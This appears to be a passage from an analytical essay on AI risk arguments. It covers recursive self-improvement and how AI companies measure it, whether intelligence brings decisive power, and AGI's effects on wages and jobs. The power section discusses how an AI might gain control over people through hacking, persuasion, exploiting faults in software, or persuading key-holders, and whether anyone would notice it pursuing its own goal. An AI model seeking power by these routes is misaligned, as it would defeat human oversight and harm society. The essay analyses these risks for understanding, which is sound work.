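An acceleration can also be short-lived. If software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. Or suppose that training a model involves two jobs, each of which takes 50 hours. If AI makes one of them a thousand times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to just over 50, and any further improvement has to come from the other job. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes code so fast at Anthropic that human review has become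 the constraint.

### Measuring AI that does AI research

The best current candidate for G is the ability to do AI research. AI companies have begun to measure this ability, but they mostly measure how much of the work AI does rather than how much AI speeds it up.

OpenAI introduced an index of self-improvement with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), its tasks include finding faults in research systems, speeding up software for AI chips and running machine-learning experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or their weights, so outsiders can't tell what an extra point means. Huxiu also objects that the index measures whether a model can take part in research, not whether the model produced by that research will be better at making the next improvement.

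Anthropic published its own index in September. It rates the company's research work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where AI does everything. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. At that level, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* adds that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None was at AL5. Anthropic has so far rated its own work, though it plans to bring in outside evaluators.

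OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, gives more detailed estimates of how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Some of the improvement may not be real, because OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes.

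People at OpenAI value the agents highly, but they might value any very useful tool as much. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of the agents a day at list prices. When OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff.

Where the ideas come from matters more, since research could stall if AI only carries out human ideas. Infobae reports that the researchers who did the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all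 the ideas they named. Anthropic has tested judgement more directly by comparing Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

None of this shows that G amplifies itself, which would require an improved system to be better at producing the next improvement. The closest published test may be one that Huxiu describes, in which a system called AIDE² ran for eight days without supervision and produced seven successive improved versions. These versions also did better on tasks the system had not seen, but nobody showed that they were better at improving another system. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys the wider literature and finds that systems have improved the way they produce later updates in limited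 settings, but that the studies don't yet establish self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

The strongest evidence of a faster pace comes from METR, which studied the question for 11 weeks with access to confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that the abilities of Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR is confident that the companies' use of more computing power for training doesn't explain this. It estimates that AI itself may account for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls that figure uncertain. It also found that AI can't yet make very significant contributions to the essential stages of training entirely on its own. Anthropic has reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration, and METR's estimate is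 slightly below twofold.

An increase in the pace of research from 1 to 1.9 is large, but it doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising. The data so far are consistent with a single boost from AI, after which the pace would stay at 1.9, and with self-sustaining feedback, which would raise it to 3, 5 and beyond with no extra people or computers.

### Whether the condition is met

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out which story is right by estimating the strength of the feedback. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They assume that tripling research effort triples algorithmic efficiency, because efficiency and the resources companies put into research have each roughly tripled every year. By their figures, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For progress to sustain itself without more people or computers, those seven points would have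 to make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

The actual gain seems to be lower than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on programmers' productivity was still doubtful. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

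Its authors stress that this calculation is very rough, and it could be wrong in either direction. They think the engineers' fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4% a point. But they also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year rather than threefold. With that figure and nothing else changed, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the engineers' 9% is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. The gain per point also appears to be rising, so an average over the past two years may understate it.

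Better data could narrow this range. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI agents, and they suggest a randomised trial to measure how much more productive research becomes when the AI is more capable. The premise missing from Good's argument is that, with people and computers held constant, each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the next one. This premise is now precise enough for such a trial to provide evidence about it. No definition of intelligence can settle whether it is true, but companies can test it without agreeing on one.

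## Whether greater problem-solving ability brings decisive power

Even if AI systems improve until they solve problems far better than people can, the argument for catastrophe still needs the premise that they would prevail in a conflict with humanity. Some critics doubt this because many problems are too hard for any mind, so a cleverer machine might get only a little further than we do. Others think power comes mostly from things other than cleverness, such as money, legal authority and control of machinery.

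### Problems that are hard for every solver

Adams wants people to reason about AI's limits from how hard problems are instead of how intelligent the AI is. He complains that people discussing superintelligence usually assume it can do anything with information, and ask only how it would act on the physical world, for example by getting a student to mix the right chemicals. Complexity theory shows limits on what a machine can do even with information. Its results are about the problems themselves, so they apply to every machine that works on the principles of the computers we know how to build, however clever it is.

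One of his examples is the travelling-salesman problem, finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With five cities there are 12 possible tours, with ten there are 181,440, and with twenty there are about 6 × 10^16. A computer that checked a billion tours a second would need about two years for twenty cities and ten million years for twenty-five. Programmers know much faster methods than checking every tour, but nobody has found an exact method that avoids such rapid growth in computing time in the worst cases.

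Complexity theorists prefer to study a yes-or-no version, such as whether there is a tour shorter than 1,000 kilometres. If somebody shows you a tour, you can check whether it is short enough by adding up the distances. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can efficiently check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. "Efficiently" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

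A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in NP into it. The yes-or-no version of the salesman's problem is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would also give one for every other problem in NP. Finding the shortest tour is "NP-hard", meaning at least as hard as everything in NP. Nearly all experts believe that no efficient method exists for any NP-complete or NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it. This conjecture is written P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that computers can solve efficiently.

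Adams suggests that anyone who wants to put obstacles around AI should build them out of hard problems, as cryptographers do to protect messages. He also expects an AI to run into many hard problems that nobody put in its way, just as people do.

### From hard problems to small consequences

Some writers have drawn a stronger conclusion than Adams does, which is that hardness will keep AI from changing the world very much. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, finds versions of this argument in Ramez Naam, whose model of self-improvement assumes that minds get harder to design, and in Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft. Filling in the missing steps, Gwern reconstructs it roughly as follows:

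1. Most of the tasks an intelligent agent has to solve are in hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the problems are small.
3. If agents can solve a task only at small sizes, the best agent will solve only slightly larger problems than the rest.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
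6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will make little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.
8. So the arrival of intelligent AI will make little difference.

Gwern considers the argument valid but thinks that all the premises about tasks, sizes and rewards are questionable or false.

The first problem is the claim that most tasks are hard. A proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns methods that find the exact answer to every instance, including the hardest, and few people need such a method. Programmers have found the exact shortest tour of as many as 85,900 cities, because practical instances are usually easier than the worst ones. An agent can also settle for an answer that is nearly right. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest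 possible.

An agent can sometimes avoid the hard problem. A warehouse robot may be bad at finding its way by sight, so the owner paints lines or barcodes on the floor. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same criticism and concludes that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of people or machines. That goes too far, since the theory has considerable bearing on codes, but the general point is right. Myhrvold's own examples also support it. He cites chess and Go as impressive successes for AI, and programs play Go far better than people do even though it is hard in the technical sense, possibly harder than anything in NP.

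Gwern also objects that complexity theory deliberately leaves out "constant factors", such as how fast a machine carries out each step. Two solvers can face the same growth in difficulty while one is a million times faster. How much the extra speed helps depends on how quickly the work grows. If the work increases with the square of the problem's size, the faster solver can handle problems a thousand times as large in the same time. If the work doubles with each extra city, it can handle only about 20 more cities, because 2^20 is roughly a million. Buying more computers helps to the same extent. So the premise that the best agent will solve only slightly larger problems is true for some problems and badly wrong for others.

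Even a slight advantage can bring a large reward when agents compete. A horse that wins by a fraction of a second gets the whole prize. Gwern's best example is from chess, where Magnus Carlsen reached a peak rating of 2882 and the program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

per game. If we ignore draws, Komodo would win 94% of single games but 99.8% of five-game matches, because a longer contest leaves less room for luck.

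Advantages can also accumulate over time, but the rate matters a great deal. If two investors start with the same amount, one who earns 1% a year more than the other will be about 64% richer after fifty years. With an advantage of 10% a year, that investor will be 117 times as rich. Gwern is right that small advantages can become crushing ones, but the example doesn't show that an AI's advantages would compound quickly. The chess example is weak for a different reason. Carlsen has to play by the rules against a single program, so he can't ask a thousand people for help or switch off its computer, as people in a conflict with a machine could try to do.

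The weakest premise is that many small effects add up to a small total. A world-class human Go player takes at least 15 years to train, while anyone with the files can copy a Go program in minutes. Millions of copies of a machine no cleverer than an ordinary worker could change the economy enormously, even if each copy had only a small effect.

Gwern also compares humans with other animals. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's, and each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before. Yet people went to the Moon and drove many other species to extinction. This is a good reply to the argument that diminishing returns imply small consequences, although culture and technology may explain much of the human advantage, as Carlsmith observed about chimpanzees.

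### Better heuristics and chaotic systems

In a passage that Gwern quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that P ≠ NP wouldn't protect us from robots, because it would probably limit human brains as much as computers. To defeat humanity, robots would only need rules of thumb that work better than the ones evolution gave us, not an efficient method for every problem in NP. Aaronson also says that a proof of P = NP might bring a robot uprising closer but wouldn't guarantee one. Because computational hardness limits both sides of a conflict, we can't use it to predict which side would win.

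One complexity theorist who discussed the essay with Gwern accepted most of its criticisms but thought it gave too little weight to problems that are hard in practice as well as in theory. Calculating the exact result of perfect play from a random position in Go might be beyond a computer the size of the galaxy. The theorist agreed that an AI doesn't need to do that to beat us at Go, but it might need to predict chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every day, forecasting ten days further ahead would require measurements about a thousand times as accurate. The theorist suspected that predicting how the world would react to an AI's political manoeuvres might be just as hopeless.

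Gwern replied with a saying usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Applied to political manoeuvres, this assumes part of what is in dispute, because a machine that could already control people's reactions would not need to seek power over them. A better reply is that an agent seldom needs long forecasts if it can watch what happens and adjust, as successful politicians do without being able to predict the next ten years. Chaos makes a secret plan with dozens of steps less believable, but it gives much less protection against an opponent who reacts faster than we do.

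### What hardness protects

Hardness helps most in encryption. A 128-bit secret key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion each second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A machine a million times faster would still need about ten million years. P ≠ NP would not be enough to make a code secure, because it concerns only the worst instances, and a secure code needs nearly every key to be hard to find. Cryptographers believe that good codes meet this stronger condition, but they haven't proved it.

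Spies therefore usually bypass the mathematics. Gwern lists methods that Edward Snowden's leaks revealed at the US National Security Agency: intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapping the cables between companies' data centres, and obtaining keys by court order or theft. An AI could try similar methods. But the complexity theorist pointed out that if an attacker has to get at the device itself, the defender knows what to guard.

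The same reasoning applies to the barriers Adams has in mind. Engineers could build a missile launcher that obeys only orders signed with a secret key, and even a superintelligence presumably couldn't forge the signature. But it might still find a fault in the launcher's software or persuade the officer who holds the key. Adams admits he has no ready-made way to turn cryptography into AI safety. His proposal could remove some of an AI's routes to power, and engineers could prove things about those routes. The security of the other routes depends on people and institutions.

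### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that people can and should stay in control of it. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they say the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence cloud our reasoning, and they propose replacing intelligence with two separate concepts, capability and power.

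Narayanan and Kapoor think human intelligence is special because people use tools and can absorb other intelligences into their own. An unaided person would do worse than an AI at many tasks, but an AI trying to take power would face people who have AI systems too. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with AI's help.

They also argue that the world limits how fast an AI can learn. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, took only a few hours to teach itself to play board games better than any person, because it could play against itself on a computer, where its mistakes did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill somebody. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies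 restrict. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, an AI can't get a bank account or shorten a drug trial just by rewriting its software.

This seems right, so defenders need to supply the premise that links intelligence to power. Some capabilities are means of getting power. A machine good at hacking can steal access, one good at trading can earn money, and one good at persuasion can get people to act for it. The machine also doesn't have to overcome every outside limit by itself. If AI systems are useful, companies and governments will give them access to bank accounts, laboratories and weapons, as Bales and colleagues suggested in their example of a military that lets AI run its drones.

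The comparison with people who use AI also assumes that the people add something. For some years, a chess player working with a program could beat the program alone. According to Gwern, by 2018 human partners no longer improved the programs' play. If the same happened in military planning, "people acting with the help of AI" would mean people approving the machine's plans, and they would be safe only if those plans served their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that war and politics, unlike chess, depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. That may remain true for a long time, but it is a prediction about particular activities and doesn't follow from the meaning of "power".

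In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects to a different step, Narayanan and Kapoor's inference that AI is continuous with past technologies, and therefore normal, because its effects arrive gradually. The blogger also thinks it is deeply wrong to call AI merely a new tool that can be controlled without technical breakthroughs. The objection to the inference is fair, since something can arrive slowly and still be unlike anything before it. But slowness still matters to whether AI gains decisive power, because it gives people time to build defences and withdraw access.

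Another difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor offer their view as a description, a prediction and a recommendation at once. Recommending that AI be kept under control doesn't show that people will do it. They also say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to estimate the probabilities of others. Someone who thinks catastrophe has a 10% chance could agree with them about the median, so their argument weakens the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain much more than the claim that it is a serious risk.

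### How much an advantage in persuasion buys

Carlsmith counts persuasion among the abilities that bring power, and researchers can measure it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, paid participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, which was an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that talked about something unrelated to politics. They weren't told whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. After the conversation, participants rated the proposal again.

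The human persuaders had strong incentives. These included prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers in every group except ordinary members of the public, who competed for £10 bonuses. The table gives the average shift in agreement, in points, compared with the control.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | none | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | a week's notice of the issues, after careers of typically 10,000 conversations | 6.9 |
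| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | eight paid hours of research on issues they chose | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | about eight more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | a written prompt | about 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments, before or after coaching, had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

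The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across the human and AI groups that number predicted persuasive effect very closely. The accuracy of the claims made little difference. Speed is one of Gwern's constant factors, and here it let the AI make more arguments than the debaters in the same quarter of an hour without needing better ones.

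The experiment doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, because the human persuaders couldn't use AI during a conversation. The software stopped them from pasting in text. If they could have pasted in the AI's replies, they would presumably have been as persuasive as the AI, but then the AI would have been doing the persuading.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for years. Compared with the control, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 6.6 pence. The AI's advantage therefore isn't limited to survey answers, although giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller concession than handing over a secret key.

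The effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effects.

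Reach may matter more than skill for gaining power over a society. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the different groups of human persuaders. Suppose a campaign's AI talks to 20,000 opponents and converts 9,600. Human persuaders who convert 30% could match that by talking to 32,000. Software can hold far more conversations than a team of canvassers, so an AI might also reach more people. But it would need access to the platforms where people talk, and most people, unlike the participants, aren't paid to talk to a stranger for 14 minutes.

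In each experimental conversation, only one side was trying to persuade. In an election or a war, rivals would also be trying to persuade people, probably with similar AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power might then go to the companies that supply the systems, since they can decide which positions their models argue for. Cheap persuasion might also help small charities compete with rich ones. In both cases, the AI's skill gives power to the people who direct the AI. Whether an AI could use the same skill for a goal of its own depends on whether it has one and whether anybody notices what it is doing.

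### Hacking and forecasting

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body where several of the persuasion researchers work, also tests whether AI systems can attack simulated computer networks. Newer systems have generally carried out more of an attack on their own than older ones. These results are more direct evidence about power than mathematics scores, because an AI could use access to computers to get money, information or more computing power.

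A test of this kind shows what a system can do to the network that the testers built. A real company may have staff who notice an intruder and disconnect the machines, and its defenders can use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities before an attacker finds them. Even a system that could break into any single company might not be able to keep control of thousands at once while governments, banks and electricity suppliers responded. Neither simulated networks nor persuasion experiments include those responses, so researchers can't combine the results to calculate the chance that an AI would defeat a society.

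Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion study bears on the prediction about persuasion but doesn't refute it, since supporting a policy or giving to charity needn't be against anyone's interests.

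The prediction about forecasting is more doubtful. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that professional forecasters still beat AI systems in a tournament that Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran from January to April 2026. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also says the best human forecasters are slightly ahead, but predicts that AI will match them in about six months. A few top forecasters told its author that they were no longer confident of beating AI.

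Matching human forecasters wouldn't contradict the prediction. Even a machine that surpassed everyone might forecast elections only slightly better than people do, if the results depend partly on chance. How much power a slightly better forecast brings depends on how often the forecaster can use it. An investor can accumulate small gains by betting on thousands of forecasts, but someone planning a coup usually gets only one attempt.

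## From general intelligence to mass job loss

For AI to end most employment, employers only have to prefer it to people; it doesn't have to defeat anyone. The argument that employers will prefer it once AGI arrives gets much of its appeal from how people define AGI.

### What the definition settles

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems wouldn't necessarily replace human workers, because they might be too expensive for most employers to use.

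Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* reports a warning by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. To explain why people think this, it starts with the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it calls the stated goal of the major AI companies. But a goal isn't evidence that a company will reach it, and this one leaves open what employers would do afterwards.

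Other definitions leave different gaps. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. 4gravitons describes AGI as a package that employers buy instead of hiring people. Such a package replaces people by definition, but no company could show that it had built one just by publishing test results.

It also matters which jobs count. Two centuries ago most people worked on farms. Machines now outperform people at most of that work, and people do other jobs. If AGI only has to outperform people at the jobs that existed when OpenAI wrote its charter, people might move to new jobs again. If it must also outperform them at any job they might invent later, they couldn't do that, but AGI would be much harder to build.

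To get from the charter's definition to mass job loss, we need further premises about

- cost: AGI will do the work for less than people are willing to accept
- computing power: there will be enough chips to do most of the work at that price
- demand: customers won't want enough other work from people
- speed: all this will happen faster than people can find or create new jobs

Ownership then determines whether people who lose their wages become poor. Adams is as dismissive of worries about the end of employment as of worries about extinction, but his complaint about the word "intelligence" barely applies here, because none of these premises contains it.

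### What a chip-hour costs

Suppose an AI system needs 0.1 chip-hours to do the care work that a person does in an hour. No employer will then pay a carer more per hour than the price of 0.1 chip-hours, which is $50 if a chip-hour costs $500 but only $0.20 if it costs $2. The AI is equally capable in both cases, so the same definition of AGI is compatible with carers being well paid or earning too little to live on.

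Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a model of the whole economy on this idea. AGI in his sense makes it feasible for computers to do all valuable work, but using a chip for one job means not using it for another. A chip-hour can cost $500 only if somebody will pay that much for what it does, which might be designing drugs. A carer who works for an hour frees a tenth of a chip-hour for drug design, and that is worth $50. (Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

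This is the principle of comparative advantage. The AI may be better than the carer at both jobs, but she gives up less by caring for people because she can't design drugs. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss Restrepo's paper using the common comparison of AGI to people as people to ants. Even an AGI that powerful might gain from trading with people, because its time has other uses.

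Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, correctly replies that comparative advantage is compatible with arbitrarily low wages. When a chip-hour costs $2, the carer still has a comparative advantage in care, but she can't live on the wage. If the legal minimum wage is $15, or if she would rather live on her savings than work for 20 cents, she won't have a job. Economists' formal models of AGI mostly leave out this step from low wages to unemployment. In the models of Restrepo and of Korinek and Suh, everybody works whatever the pay, so the results are about wages rather than unemployment.

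Comparative advantage does not guarantee that any occupation will be left to people either. Suppose AI specialised in producing energy while people did all the deliveries, and the economy needed both in order to grow. Adding chips would increase the supply of energy but not deliveries, so companies would gain by moving some chips to deliveries. Restrepo points out that when a large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods and so determine their relative price. In his model, AI is the large country. People can still make deliveries, but their pay depends on what it would cost to have a machine make them.

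A wage of 20 cents may buy more than it seems to, because an hour of care would also cost 20 cents. If the prices of food and housing fell as much as the wage, the carer would be no worse off. Whether she is worse off therefore depends on whether anything she needs stays expensive.

### Whether some work stays out of reach

The word "most" in OpenAI's definition matters a great deal. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, define AGI as the ability to perform *all* the tasks people can, and model what happens to wages on the way there. They divide work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines first take over the tasks that need the least computing. The tasks complement one another, as cooking and washing up do in a restaurant, so doing much more of one is not much use without more of the other.

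Early automation raises wages in this model. Machines do some tasks in abundance, and the people who do the remaining ones become more valuable. But as machines take over more tasks, people crowd into the few that are left. Labour stays scarce only while capital per worker is above

Φ / (1 − Φ)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, and a unit of capital is enough to replace one worker. When machines can do half the tasks, the economy needs more than one unit of capital per worker. At 90% it needs more than nine, and at 99% more than 99. If investment doesn't keep up, a worker earns only as much as the unit of capital that could replace her.

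Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year | Rise roughly in step with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
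| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

With the model's parameters, the wage starts at about 1.4 units of output and collapses by nearly two-thirds, to 0.5. In the AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. The scenario with a bout of automation shows that wages can collapse without AGI and recover once investment catches up.

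The dates in the table are assumptions: Korinek and Suh took the 20 years and the 5 years from a guess Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. They also make an assumption about how many very hard tasks there are. If there are always enough tasks that machines can't yet do, wages can rise forever. If human brains can do only tasks of limited complexity, machines will eventually do them all. A system that outperforms people at *most* valuable work is compatible with either case, so we can't tell from the charter's definition whether wages would rise or collapse.

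People may also keep some jobs because nobody wants a machine to do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing even if machines were able to do everything. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses a similar possibility, a "relational sector" where customers value having a person do the work. In *Discussion* (2025), a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian give the example of athletes, whom spectators pay partly to see struggle. People still follow Magnus Carlsen's games even though chess programs play better.

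Restrepo is less sure that customers will insist on people. He imagines an AI therapist that knows you perfectly, is always available and never gets tired. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. His argument is convincing for diagnosis but not for sport. The premise about demand depends on what share of their money people would spend on things like sport, which nobody knows yet.

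Even secure jobs might pay badly. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts or hospitality. In his model, machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves, because so many people are available to do it that wages are too low to make a machine worthwhile.

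OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that people's role will become more important as AI improves, because people will set the direction and decide what is worth doing. That prediction is consistent with the charter, which allows that people may still be better at some work. But an important role for people needn't mean many jobs, because a company may need only ten people to set the direction for a thousand AI agents.

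### Whether anything besides computing power is scarce

Restrepo proves that total wages would be higher with AGI than in an economy that had never had AI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people had before, they would produce as much as they used to. But in a competitive economy no rearrangement can increase total output, so these workers must already have been producing, and earning, at least that much outside the zone.

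The proof is valid, but it is about the total across all workers, so some could lose a lot. It also compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power. Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated, and that it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving to full automation. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs.

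Total wages could rise while becoming a negligible share of the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. At the top of the range for brains, ten billion people would supply 10^28, or one part in 10^26 of the computers' total, and nearly all income would go to the owners of computers.

The assumption about scarce resources is the one Barnett rejects. Workers who moved to a zone without AI would need land and energy, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Barnett starts with a standard formula for output,

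Y = A × L^a × K^b

where A is the level of technology, L is labour (human and AI), K is capital such as factories and roads, and a and b measure how much each contributes. Under competition, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is

a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 due to land. If AGI increases the supply of labour a hundredfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If capital also increases a hundredfold, wages still fall by 37%, because the amount of land stays the same. Technology would have to become about 58% more productive to keep wages steady in this second case.

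AGI might well bring that much progress, and Barnett thinks technology may keep wages up for many years, but he doesn't expect it to do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more AI workers will mean lower wages. In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long because workers starved and labour became scarce again. AI workers need only energy, possibly less than a person does, so their numbers could keep growing even after wages fell too low for people to live on.

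Barnett calls the argument "not airtight" and puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The 30,000-year calculation supports only the claim that progress must slow eventually. Expecting wages to collapse within a century also requires believing that AI will make most of the possible progress by then, or that factories and roads will lag far behind the supply of AI workers.

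In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages rise forever. When they add a scarce resource that accounts for a tenth of production, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital. Restrepo could reply that AI would help people get more out of land and energy. He also notes that wages and income from land combined would still be higher than before AI. Workers who own land could then gain as landowners what they lose in wages, but workers who own nothing would be worse off.

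### How quickly companies could replace people

A carer can earn no more per hour than the cost of the chip-hours AI needs to do an hour of her work. Both the number of chip-hours and their price can fall. If better algorithms cut the number from 0.1 to 0.001, the limit is 50 cents an hour even when a chip-hour costs $500.

Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms did as much for language models between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. More efficient hardware contributed a factor of only 45. They doubt that either trend can continue indefinitely, since chip components are approaching the size of atoms and algorithms have theoretical limits. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, though the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. Companies can still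 buy more chips, but that won't push the price of a chip-hour below the cost of making and running the chip.

Even when AI can do a job, replacing people may not be profitable. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for some tasks computer vision could already perform, it will be worth employing people for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. This is good evidence that automation can be feasible long before it is profitable, but the estimate dates from 2024 and is about systems for particular visual tasks. A general system might be cheaper for each employer because millions of users would share its development cost.

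How quickly AI affects workers also depends on whether automation is limited by a shortage of chips or by not knowing how to automate a task. Restrepo shows that if chips are scarce, wages change gradually as companies can afford to automate one task after another. If chips are plentiful, a company can automate a task as soon as somebody discovers how, and wages may drop suddenly. In that case, workers whose tasks machines still can't do may be paid very well until somebody automates those too, so high pay in a profession doesn't mean it is safe from automation.

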